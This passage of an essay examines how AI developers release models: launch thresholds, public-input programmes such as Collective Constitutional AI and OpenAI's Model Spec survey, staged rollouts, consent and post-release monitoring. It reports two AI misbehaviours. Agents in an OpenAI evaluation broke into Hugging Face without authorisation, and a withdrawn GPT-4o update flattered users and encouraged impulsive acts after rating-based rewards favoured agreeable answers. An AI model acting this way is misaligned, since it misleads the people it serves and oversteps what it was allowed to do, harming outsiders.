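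OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives some idea of what the company counts as success. It lists three goals: to deploy models iteratively in ways that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. The company admits that these can conflict. Deployment is one of the goals here, whereas in OpenAI's public argument it is a means of learning how to make AI safe.

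Developers also write their own launch thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up the improvement of AI itself. If a model reached the "High" level in any of them, the company had to have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needed safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and a committee of the board oversaw the process. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

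Such thresholds improve on the GPT-2 release, for which OpenAI set none. But they cover only extreme harms. The 2025 framework tracked a risk only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Under a rule like this, neither widespread cheating in schools nor the loss of junior translators' jobs can delay a launch. OpenAI deals with some slower harms through its usage rules and the Model Spec, but these govern how people may use a model and how it should respond, not whether the company releases it.

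### A hypothesis that OpenAI could have tested

A threshold of this kind amounts to a hypothesis about the model, for example that it cannot give a novice much help with a weapon. Developers rarely state a hypothesis about society that a release could disprove. Researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere came fairly close in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, when they estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. But they declined to predict how quickly people would adopt the models, so no later figure on jobs or wages could have contradicted their estimate.

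OpenAI could have stated a testable hypothesis about schools before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It knew from GPT-2 that people would want to tell machine-written text from human writing, and it had measured the accuracy of its own detector in 2019. It might have predicted that teachers using its tools would recognise at least nine in ten essays written by the chatbot and wrongly accuse no more than one in a hundred honest students. A few dozen schools could have tested this for a term.

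OpenAI released a new detector two months after the launch. By the company's own figures, the tool recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so the hypothesis would have failed on both counts. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

The choice of an acceptable error rate matters too. A teacher who marks 1,200 honest essays a year would make about 12 false accusations if the detector wrongly flagged one in a hundred, and about 108 at its actual rate. An engineer might think 12 a good result, but a teacher who has to face the students and their parents might not. Deciding how many false accusations are acceptable takes no knowledge of how the detector works, so teachers, students and parents could have helped set the limit before the trial.

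### Programmes that ask the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. OpenAI's nonprofit began in May 2023 with *Democratic inputs to AI*, a call for teams to design and test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Ten teams would each receive $100,000 and try their method on at least 500 people. OpenAI suggested eight policy questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice or offer emotional support, and teams could also write their own. The grants covered only model behaviour, and the results did not bind OpenAI.

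Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten, and the company published their code and the main lessons in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on vaccine information and other subjects that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Its participants also gave 85% support on average to a clause requiring regular updates to the policy as AI's capabilities changed and people understood the issues better, in line with Dewey's idea of policies as working hypotheses.

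The company did not report that any team's results had changed a product. It said it would form a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models.

Participants had more control over the agenda in a separate assembly that OpenAI ran in June 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs methods of public participation. A speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government body for digital innovation, describes an online forum for which 1,000 Americans had set the agenda together through a survey. A company can evidently let the public choose the topics, though OpenAI did not do so in its later survey on the Model Spec.

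### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further technically by training a model on what people told it. Its method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, an AI picks the better of two possible answers according to principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and the developer uses these choices to adjust the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public write the list.

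The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and told them that the result would be rules for training a chatbot. They supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them taken directly from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted on statements and could add more. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

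The organisers then needed a rule for choosing among the 275. Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, two in this case, and estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement. Multiplying the two probabilities gave the score:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If everyone in a large group agrees but only 10% of a small one does, the score is 0.10, although the statement would easily win a majority vote, so the method protects minorities. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution to make the training more likely to work, so the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

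Only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of stereotypes. Human raters noticed little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

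But the model trained on the public's clauses was for research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of those clauses to train a model that it released, which is a small but real effect. By contrast, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as its authors and thanks outside reviewers, of whom Willison counted fifteen by name. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that publishing the document lets people understand it and give useful feedback, so most people can comment only on a finished text.

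### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI has come closest to changing its rules through public input in the project that *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the requests, mostly on subjects where people could reasonably disagree, and had written the answers with its own models.

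OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. A researcher or a reasoning model turned the differences into proposed changes, and staff decided in an internal review which to adopt. The company did not ask the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

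*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the software vendor LLMBase, lists the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported letting models tailor political content to particular people, but the company refused because of the risk of mass targeting. It put off allowing erotica for adults. The refusal on tailored political content is easy to defend, since someone ranking answers to a single request has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. But OpenAI designed the exercise that way and mentioned this weakness.

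In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up with *CoVal*, a dataset of criteria that the same participants had rated or written for particular requests. After cleaning, it contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. In a later test, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI released CoVal as an experimental dataset and stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not the company's. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so they could not persuade one another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms that help keep humanity in control of AI. An earlier form for public comments on the Spec has closed, according to OpenAI's *The Model Spec Feedback*.

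| Programme | Who set the agenda | Question open to the public | Binding? | Could participants propose non-release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, OpenAI, 2023–24 | OpenAI set the scope; teams could add questions | How models should behave | No | No, outside the grant's scope |
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic, 2023 | Organisers set the scope; participants wrote most statements | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Only for a research model | No, participants wrote rules for a chatbot |
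| Collective alignment survey, OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI chose the requests and answers | Which of four answers is best | No, internal review decided | No |
| CoVal, OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI chose the requests | What a good answer should do or avoid | No, a research dataset | No |

### Grading the survey

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power a programme like these gives away. It starts with a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide something alone, and counts how many of five roles that authority has handed to a democratic process, from none at level 0 to all five at level 5. They define a democratic process as collective decision-making in which participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. The framework can be applied to OpenAI's 2025 survey, for example.

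Level 1 requires the process to inform the authority's decision, but the authority may decide when to start it, choose the question and interpret the answer. OpenAI did all three, and the results led to some changes in the Spec, so the survey reaches level 1.

At level 2, the process must produce a specific decision, such as a finished rule, that takes effect by default. The authority can change or veto that decision only by following a procedure or criteria it set beforehand. The survey doesn't meet this level because participants produced rankings and comments, which OpenAI's staff and models turned into rules, and because internal reviewers could consider anything they thought relevant, including product changes already under way.

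The survey doesn't reach any of the higher levels either. Level 3 makes any feasible result binding, but OpenAI could refuse what participants wanted and sometimes did. Level 4 requires the authority to promise in advance that a binding process will start whenever some condition arises, but OpenAI decided for itself when to hold a survey. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes, and the survey didn't give participants that power.

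The survey therefore stays at level 1, the level Ovadya and colleagues tentatively give Collective Constitutional AI. They say Anthropic could have reached level 2 by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's statements, and level 3 by promising to adopt the result. OpenAI could similarly have announced that it would reject any rule that allowed mass political targeting, let participants vote on the drafted rules, and adopted the rest.

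The framework also covers the quality of the process, because binding an organisation to a bad process can produce bad decisions. OpenAI's survey does well on openness, since the company published its data and methods. It does less well on representation, because participants had to read English, and poorly on deliberation, because they worked alone and did not weigh one principle against another. These faults are a good reason not to treat the 2025 results as binding, but a weaker reason to make the next survey non-binding too, because OpenAI could fix most of them.

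Companies can give up more power than this when they want to. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, although nobody chose its members to represent the public. Its broader policy advice is not binding and counts as level 1. Ovadya and colleagues say a company might put its decisions on releasing new models at level 2, and they list safety thresholds for release among the questions that people might reasonably settle democratically.

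### Do the organisers take the product for granted?

None of the programmes in the table asked participants whether to release a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants could propose rules, and the organisers adapted one suggestion into "the AI should never sexually harass users". But they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no constitution could give the model that ability. They would presumably also have removed "Do not release this", since it isn't a rule for a chatbot's behaviour.

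Critics think this limit matters more than any flaw in the surveys. Kris Rose, a governance specialist who works at IBM, contrasts technology "imposed upon a skeptical public" with technology that developers create together with the public. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) attributes much of Americans' anxiety to companies building the future without the people they are building it for. Some of the questions people care about are certainly not on the companies' lists. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, a view that people cannot express by ranking four chatbot answers.

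Not all critics would have the public decide on releases. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens who would select three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. This would give citizens real power over how models behave, but developers would still decide what to build and when to launch it.

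OpenAI had already answered part of the criticism in its 2023 call. It described the grants as complements to government regulation, not substitutes, and warned against "participation washing", or staging public involvement to make a decision look legitimate. It limited the call to model behaviour because researchers could test a recommendation by comparing a modified model with the original. It also wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) adds that broad public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and the emphasis on disability supports this. Ovadya and colleagues defend gradual progress in general, because organisations and the public need practice and taking on too much at once can backfire.

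These reasons were good in 2023, but they are less convincing after three years in which OpenAI's programmes have kept to the same kind of question and left the decision with the company. Researchers can also test recommendations about release, for instance by comparing schools with and without a chatbot. A company that considers public oversight of deployment necessary could at least ask a representative group which harms should delay a launch, even if it did not promise to follow the answer. Instead, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October the leading AI companies were setting up a national structure for governing themselves. Answering to each other may well make companies more careful, but it does not give the public any part in framing a release.

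### Must release come before the public?

Defenders of release can draw on Dewey, because in his account consequences create a public. They can argue that a technology has no consequences before its release, and therefore no public, so anyone the company consults is guessing about something they have never used. On this view, a release creates a public rather than bypassing one, and its members can ask sensible questions because they know from experience what problems the technology causes.

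The programmes themselves provide some evidence for this. Collective Constitutional AI reports that its pilot data were poor until it screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, despite attempts to teach participants about the subject. It cites a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large minority. The day-to-day changes of opinion that OpenAI's teams saw also look like those of people who had not yet had much reason to form a view.

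But Dewey's account depends on people perceiving consequences and wanting to control them, and people can perceive some consequences before suffering them. Residents near a planned chemical works often organise before it opens because they know what happened near other works. While OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2 model, outside researchers likewise found that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda. The people whom the organisers screened out could also be affected by generative AI without knowing about it. Some of them may have had children whose classmates were already using it.

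The defence also covers fewer releases than developers need it to. It is most convincing for ChatGPT in 2022, when few people had used a capable chatbot, but a public for such systems has formed since. If lessons carry over from one system to the next, as OpenAI's argument requires, people who have lived with the last system know enough to help frame the test of the new one. If the new system is too different for their experience to help, the developer's experience will not help much either, and the safety case for learning by release becomes much weaker.

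The argument does justify exposing enough people for a public to form, but that may take far fewer people than a general release would reach. Suppose a developer wants to offer a new tutoring system to schools. Forty schools agree to take part, and a random twenty get the system for a term. Teachers, parents and older students meet beforehand to choose what the trial should measure and what result would end it. They meet again halfway through and may change their questions in light of their experience. Participants then help design the test for the next few hundred schools. The trial delays wider release by a term, but it creates the public that defenders say is missing. Unlike volunteers in public red-teaming, who look for faults in a model, participants also decide what counts as a fault.

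Who chooses the participants would matter, because a developer that picked only enthusiastic schools would learn little about the others, much as OpenAI's teams learned less about people who were not online. Participants would also need some power over the next stage, as in a citizens' assembly that can make binding decisions, because otherwise the developer could ignore the result.

A trial in twenty schools cannot show what happens to junior jobs when every employer uses the same system, or to the news when machines write most of what people read. A term is too short to show whether children who learn to write with a chatbot write worse as adults. Students in the other twenty schools may also use a rival's product at home, which would weaken the comparison.

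The Deweyan defence holds for effects like these, because some of them appear only after very many people have used a system for a long time. But before a wide release, the people likely to be affected could help choose which figures someone outside the company should collect from the start, such as the number of trainees hired in translation and customer service. If a public formed around those jobs three years later, its members could compare new figures with the early ones. Without early figures, they would have to argue from memory, probably against a company with years of its own data.

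## Who is exposed to a release, and on what terms

A trial in twenty schools would expose a few thousand students to a new system, and their parents would know about it. A general release has no such limit. By September 2026, about 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week. What they knew about the system when they started, and how easily they could stop using it, depended on how it reached them.

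### From the developer's staff to everyone else

A developer's own staff usually use a new model first, knowing that it is unfinished and that testing it is part of their job. But internal use can also affect outsiders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the company's preparations for releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, warns that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm by acting without authorisation, during development as well as after release. OpenAI had already experienced this when agents taking part in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to join the evaluation and had no way to leave it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

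Outside testers are the best informed of all the people a model reaches, and they can stop testing it. Some are specialists the developer asks to look for faults, and others work for governments. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access for independent evaluations. Testers examine the model more than they are subject to it, so their work reveals little about how it will affect schools or workplaces.

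Selected customers also know that they have early access, and they can give it up. But an organisation that accepts early access decides for many other people. The bank JPMorganChase was among the first partners to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. The bank's depositors had no say in that decision, though they would benefit if the model found a flaw in time and suffer if it damaged the bank's systems.

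Paying users choose to subscribe and can cancel. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI told them that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work and that it would keep adjusting the checks, so they had some notice that the company was still learning. But OpenAI's total of more than 100 million paying users includes subscriptions that businesses buy for their staff. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra describes controls that let an organisation start with a limited configuration and expand it. Managers can use these to run a cautious trial, but an employee may find it hard to drop out. Mollen (2025) asks how anyone could meaningfully opt out of a system in a workplace or a government office in *LLMs beyond the lab*, a study of the ethics of testing language models in real settings.

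Most ChatGPT users are on the free version. OpenAI launched the chatbot as a "free research preview", according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Early users could guess from the label that they were helping with research, but not what the company wanted to find out or what result would end the preview. Since April 2023 users have been able to keep conversations of their choice out of OpenAI's training data without giving up ChatGPT. Some early users were probably children. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 partly because OpenAI did not verify ages at registration.

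AI models also reach people who never sought out a chatbot, through other firms' products. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to the technology behind ChatGPT through an API, and the messaging app Snapchat and the grocery service Instacart were among the first to build it in. Firms that build such products have some control, since OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* explains how to lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. But as Mollen points out, a firm that only buys access cannot alter the underlying model when something goes wrong. It can only change how it uses the model or stop using it. Its customers have even less choice, because avoiding the model may mean giving up the app.

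At first, most of the people a release could affect had never used the product. Pew Research Center survey data released in May 2023 showed that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Teachers were among the first non-users to notice the effects. Judges and opposing lawyers later received briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Because these people were not users, they could not opt out by cancelling an account. Mollen adds that when a test takes place in the middle of ordinary life, researchers may be unable to identify the people it has harmed, and so cannot compensate them.

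### A trial of one per cent

ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the weekly user figures that OpenAI has announced. The last column below shows how many people a trial limited to 1% of those users would include.

| Date | People using ChatGPT each week | One per cent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 1 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 2 million |
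| December 2024 | 300 million | 3 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 8 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 9 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | over 10 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 12 million |

A trial on 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in September 2026 would have covered more people than live in Greece. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, ChatGPT had gained about 200 million weekly users in the previous two months, twice its weekly audience in late 2023.

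These numbers grew because more people wanted the product, and no one had to decide after each stage whether the results justified the next. Van de Poel's conditions would require such a decision, since they include containing risks and scaling up deliberately. He takes the idea of deliberate scaling from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued for "piecemeal social engineering". Popper wanted reformers to try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their errors there, instead of transforming the whole of society at once. Mistakes then do less damage, and reformers learn more because they can study one stage before beginning the next.

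For many harms, a trial could be far smaller than 1%. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 30,000 users would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case, because the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

One case would not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because most harms also have other causes. Suppose that a certain harm affects one person in 1,000 each year without the chatbot and 1.2 in 1,000 with it. Among 10,000 users and 10,000 similar people without access, researchers would expect about 12 and 10 cases, a gap that chance could easily produce. With a million people in each group, they would expect 1,200 and 1,000. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(1,200 + 1,000), or 47 cases, so a gap of 200 would be strong evidence that the chatbot caused the extra cases. A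 million users is less than 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's audience in September 2026.

Who is exposed to a release matters as much as how many people are. If a developer gave a chatbot to 1 per cent of students, picked at random, about three-quarters of classes of thirty would have no student with access, and few teachers would need to change the homework they set. If the developer gave it to every student in a few towns, the same number in total, it would see how teachers, parents and local employers respond.

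### What a general release cannot teach

A designed trial has a limited population, a comparison group, a protocol setting out beforehand what will be measured and for how long, and a stopping rule specifying which results will end the trial early. Governments have tested social policies this way. In the United States, the Income Maintenance Experiments of 1968 to 1982, which tested guaranteed incomes for poorer families, used randomised comparison groups as far as possible.

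The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to some tests of AI. According to Mollen, researchers who test high-risk systems in real settings outside official test programmes must obtain informed consent and give vulnerable people extra protection. They must also draw up a plan stating the goals and duration, register it in an EU-wide database and submit it to the authorities. A company would need such a plan to test exam-marking software in twenty schools, but not to open a general chatbot to the students of every school in Europe.

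Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a technology into society is a genuine experiment. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, controls the conditions and can end the experiment at will. A technology in society works only together with laws, organisations and people, who act for their own reasons and may try to change the system from within, so nobody controls it all from outside. If the developer also alters the product along the way, it becomes unclear which version the results describe. Kroes therefore advises caution in applying the moral rules of experiments, such as informed consent, to new technologies.

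His argument weakens the claims of developers more than those of their critics. A company that updates its model every few months and cannot say what would have happened without the updates has a weaker basis for claiming that release teaches it how society responds. But the critics' moral worry is that people are exposed to risks nobody can yet assess, and this holds whether or not the exposure meets a scientist's definition of an experiment.

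Once nearly everyone has access, researchers lose the comparison group. If 18-year-olds write worse essays in 2028 than in 2022, chatbots may be the cause, but so may phones, changes in teaching or pandemic school closures. Researchers could compare students who use chatbots with the few who do not, but those few would probably differ in other ways, such as their parents' income or their attitude to school. Their teachers would also have redesigned their homework because of chatbots. About six-sevenths of the world's people did not use ChatGPT in a given week in September 2026, but many of them are very young or very old, or lack reliable internet, so they are a poor comparison for the rest.

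Developers already delay access for some users, and they could use those delays to keep a comparison group for a while. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in December OpenAI opened Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, to more subscription plans and to European subscribers who had not had it before. Because OpenAI widened access by plan and region, the first users differed from later ones. If it had chosen at random which regions went first, and let outsiders collect the same data in every region, the regions still waiting would have served as the comparison. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the product but some wait longer.

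### Who received the restricted models of 2026

In 2026, developers limited who could use some of their most capable models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic invited these organisations to give defenders a head start, because the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

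In June the US government took over part of the selection by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it suitable for general use. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Later that month, the Commerce Department allowed it to restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), for a limited group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (GovCon Wire). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had lifted the export controls by 1 July, and that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

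Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2 in late November. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way in September. The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It released the rest of the model much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme, would receive it first and that most paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days". Gulf News' *New GPT-6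 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* describes the first recipients as cybersecurity customers. Starting with them made sense for safety, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, as Fortune (2026) reported that it saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream.

These rollouts met van de Poel's condition on containment for one kind of danger, and they showed that developers can hold back a function for months when they consider it dangerous enough. They were weak tests of a model's effect on society, because the companies and the government chose recipients who could defend computer systems rather than people who resembled those a wider release would affect. A few days between the first customers and the next group may be long enough to catch a technical fault, but not to see what happens in schools or offices.

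Choosing who gets access also divides the risks unequally. A small hospital outside the chosen group may run software with the same flaws as a launch partner's but lack the tool that finds them. OpenAI has offered $10 million in credits to defenders with few resources. Some unfairness is unavoidable, because no developer could include every defender without also giving some attackers access. But it would be easier to justify if someone other than the seller chose the participants, using published criteria.

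### Can the public consent?

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, argues that companies are experimenting on the public without the checks that protect the subjects of medical research. Her essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, begins with Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service studied syphilis for four decades. Outrage at such cases led bioethicists to write protections for human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code. Generative AI has no comparable way to consider harm in advance. Taylor links this to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which firms release an unfinished product and watch how people use it. Her examples include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file invented citations, and she thinks such cases weaken the shared facts that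 courts, doctors and public debate rely on.

Taylor's main objection is that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although she sees them as the subjects of the experiment. She wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to cover digital tests and to make someone accountable for them.

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, supports her by asking why university researchers who test something on people normally need approval from an ethics committee, while companies doing the same thing usually do not. He considers whether the difference is justified because company tests are less risky, take place in different conditions, serve different goals or involve people with different professional duties. He rejects the first three reasons and finds the fourth harder to settle.

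Mollen's main example is a study in which Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge or consent, to find out whether their own posts became happier or sadder. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had collected the data before the university's researchers received it. So the users did not get the protection that a university study would normally have given them. Mollen concedes that relaxing the rules for universities would also remove the inconsistency between them and companies, and that there is little evidence on whether ethics rules reduce abuses.

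OpenAI defends its releases partly by what it learns from them, so it can hardly deny that they are tests by replying, as a developer might, that it is selling a product and not doing research. Mollen expressly leaves aside the broader idea that introducing any technology is a social experiment, but this point about OpenAI doesn't depend on it.

Even so, Taylor's comparison with medicine does not mean that every affected person should sign a consent form. A patient in a drug trial bears most of the risk herself, and doctors can usually tell her what might go wrong. Some AI risks are similar, such as a chatbot giving one user bad advice. Others are more like a chemical plant exploding, which harms the whole neighbourhood. If criminals use a released model to attack a power grid, many of the people who lose electricity would have refused the release, and many would have agreed to it. The developer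 could not have identified them in advance, and nobody had the information they would have needed to decide. Asking all of them would also have given each one a veto, which is one of van de Poel's reasons for rejecting individual consent.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed a compromise in which a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to risk would consent for them after the relevant information had been widely published. Van de Poel objects that they do not say whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would bring back the veto, and he doubts that majority approval would still count as informed consent.

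Defenders of release can point instead to the hundreds of millions of people who have chosen to accept OpenAI's terms of service and who come back every week. Their return is evidence that they find the product useful, and it would be patronising to treat every adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe as a research subject in need of protection. When the risks are known and fall only on the user, a free choice with clear information is probably enough consent.

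Accepting the terms of service gives only limited consent to a release. A student who clicks "accept" cannot accept a risk on her teacher's behalf, or agree to one that nobody has discovered yet. The terms cover her use of the product, but they don't state what the company hopes to learn from releasing it or which findings would lead it to stop. An employee whose firm has adopted the system has little freedom to refuse, and everyone has less as more services come to depend on the same few models.

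Some critics want to replace these individual choices with a vote. In his 2026 Daily Maverick column *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, Steven Boykey Sidley complains that nobody held a referendum before a few companies put AI into billions of lives, though he admits he has "no idea" what the ballot paper would ask. A yes-or-no vote on AI would give a developer almost no guidance on how to release a particular system. An elected body, or a regulator acting for it, could answer a narrower question, such as whether a company may offer a new agent to the residents of five named regions for six months, with five similar regions as a comparison, and what rise in fraud or job losses would end the trial.

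## Who sees the results

A regulator who wants to end a trial once fraud or job losses pass some limit needs somebody to count them. After a general release, nobody has that task. The developer collects a lot of data about its product and publishes some of it, but it has little commercial reason to measure what happens to people who don't use it.

### What developers record and what they publish

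Conversations with a chatbot pass through the developer's computers, which normally log them. The developer can see from the logs how often people return and what they ask for. Users also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an A/B test, the developer gives a small share of users a new version of the model and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Staff also search for accounts used for fraud or hacking and close them.

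Staff could not read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so developers use software to summarise them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations and has Claude write a label for each group. Clio can reveal uses of the model that nobody had thought to look for.

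Outsiders see much less. A system card usually appears on the day of release, so it covers earlier tests but not what happens after the release. Developers also publish studies of how people use their products and reports on misuse they have caught, but they choose the questions and the cases. Independent groups keep incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Dai and colleagues, most entries are news events, which can involve any AI system. One recent entry concerned police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. These databases can show how often journalists report a kind of harm, but not how often a particular chatbot causes it.

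Some of the most important questions about society can't be answered from either set of records. If a student has a chatbot write his essays, the developer has the conversations and the school has his exam marks, but neither can tell whether he has stopped learning to write. The developer can count requests for translation, but not the trainee posts that translation agencies no longer advertise. It also can't tell whether people who confide in a chatbot talk less to their friends.

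In separate work, Dai and colleagues studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support rose substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers believe someone could have spotted the rise almost as it happened. But without usage data, which OpenAI had, they could not say how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether the new model caused the rise. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a year after GPT-4o came out, OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

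### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI made this admission after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The fault arose in the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

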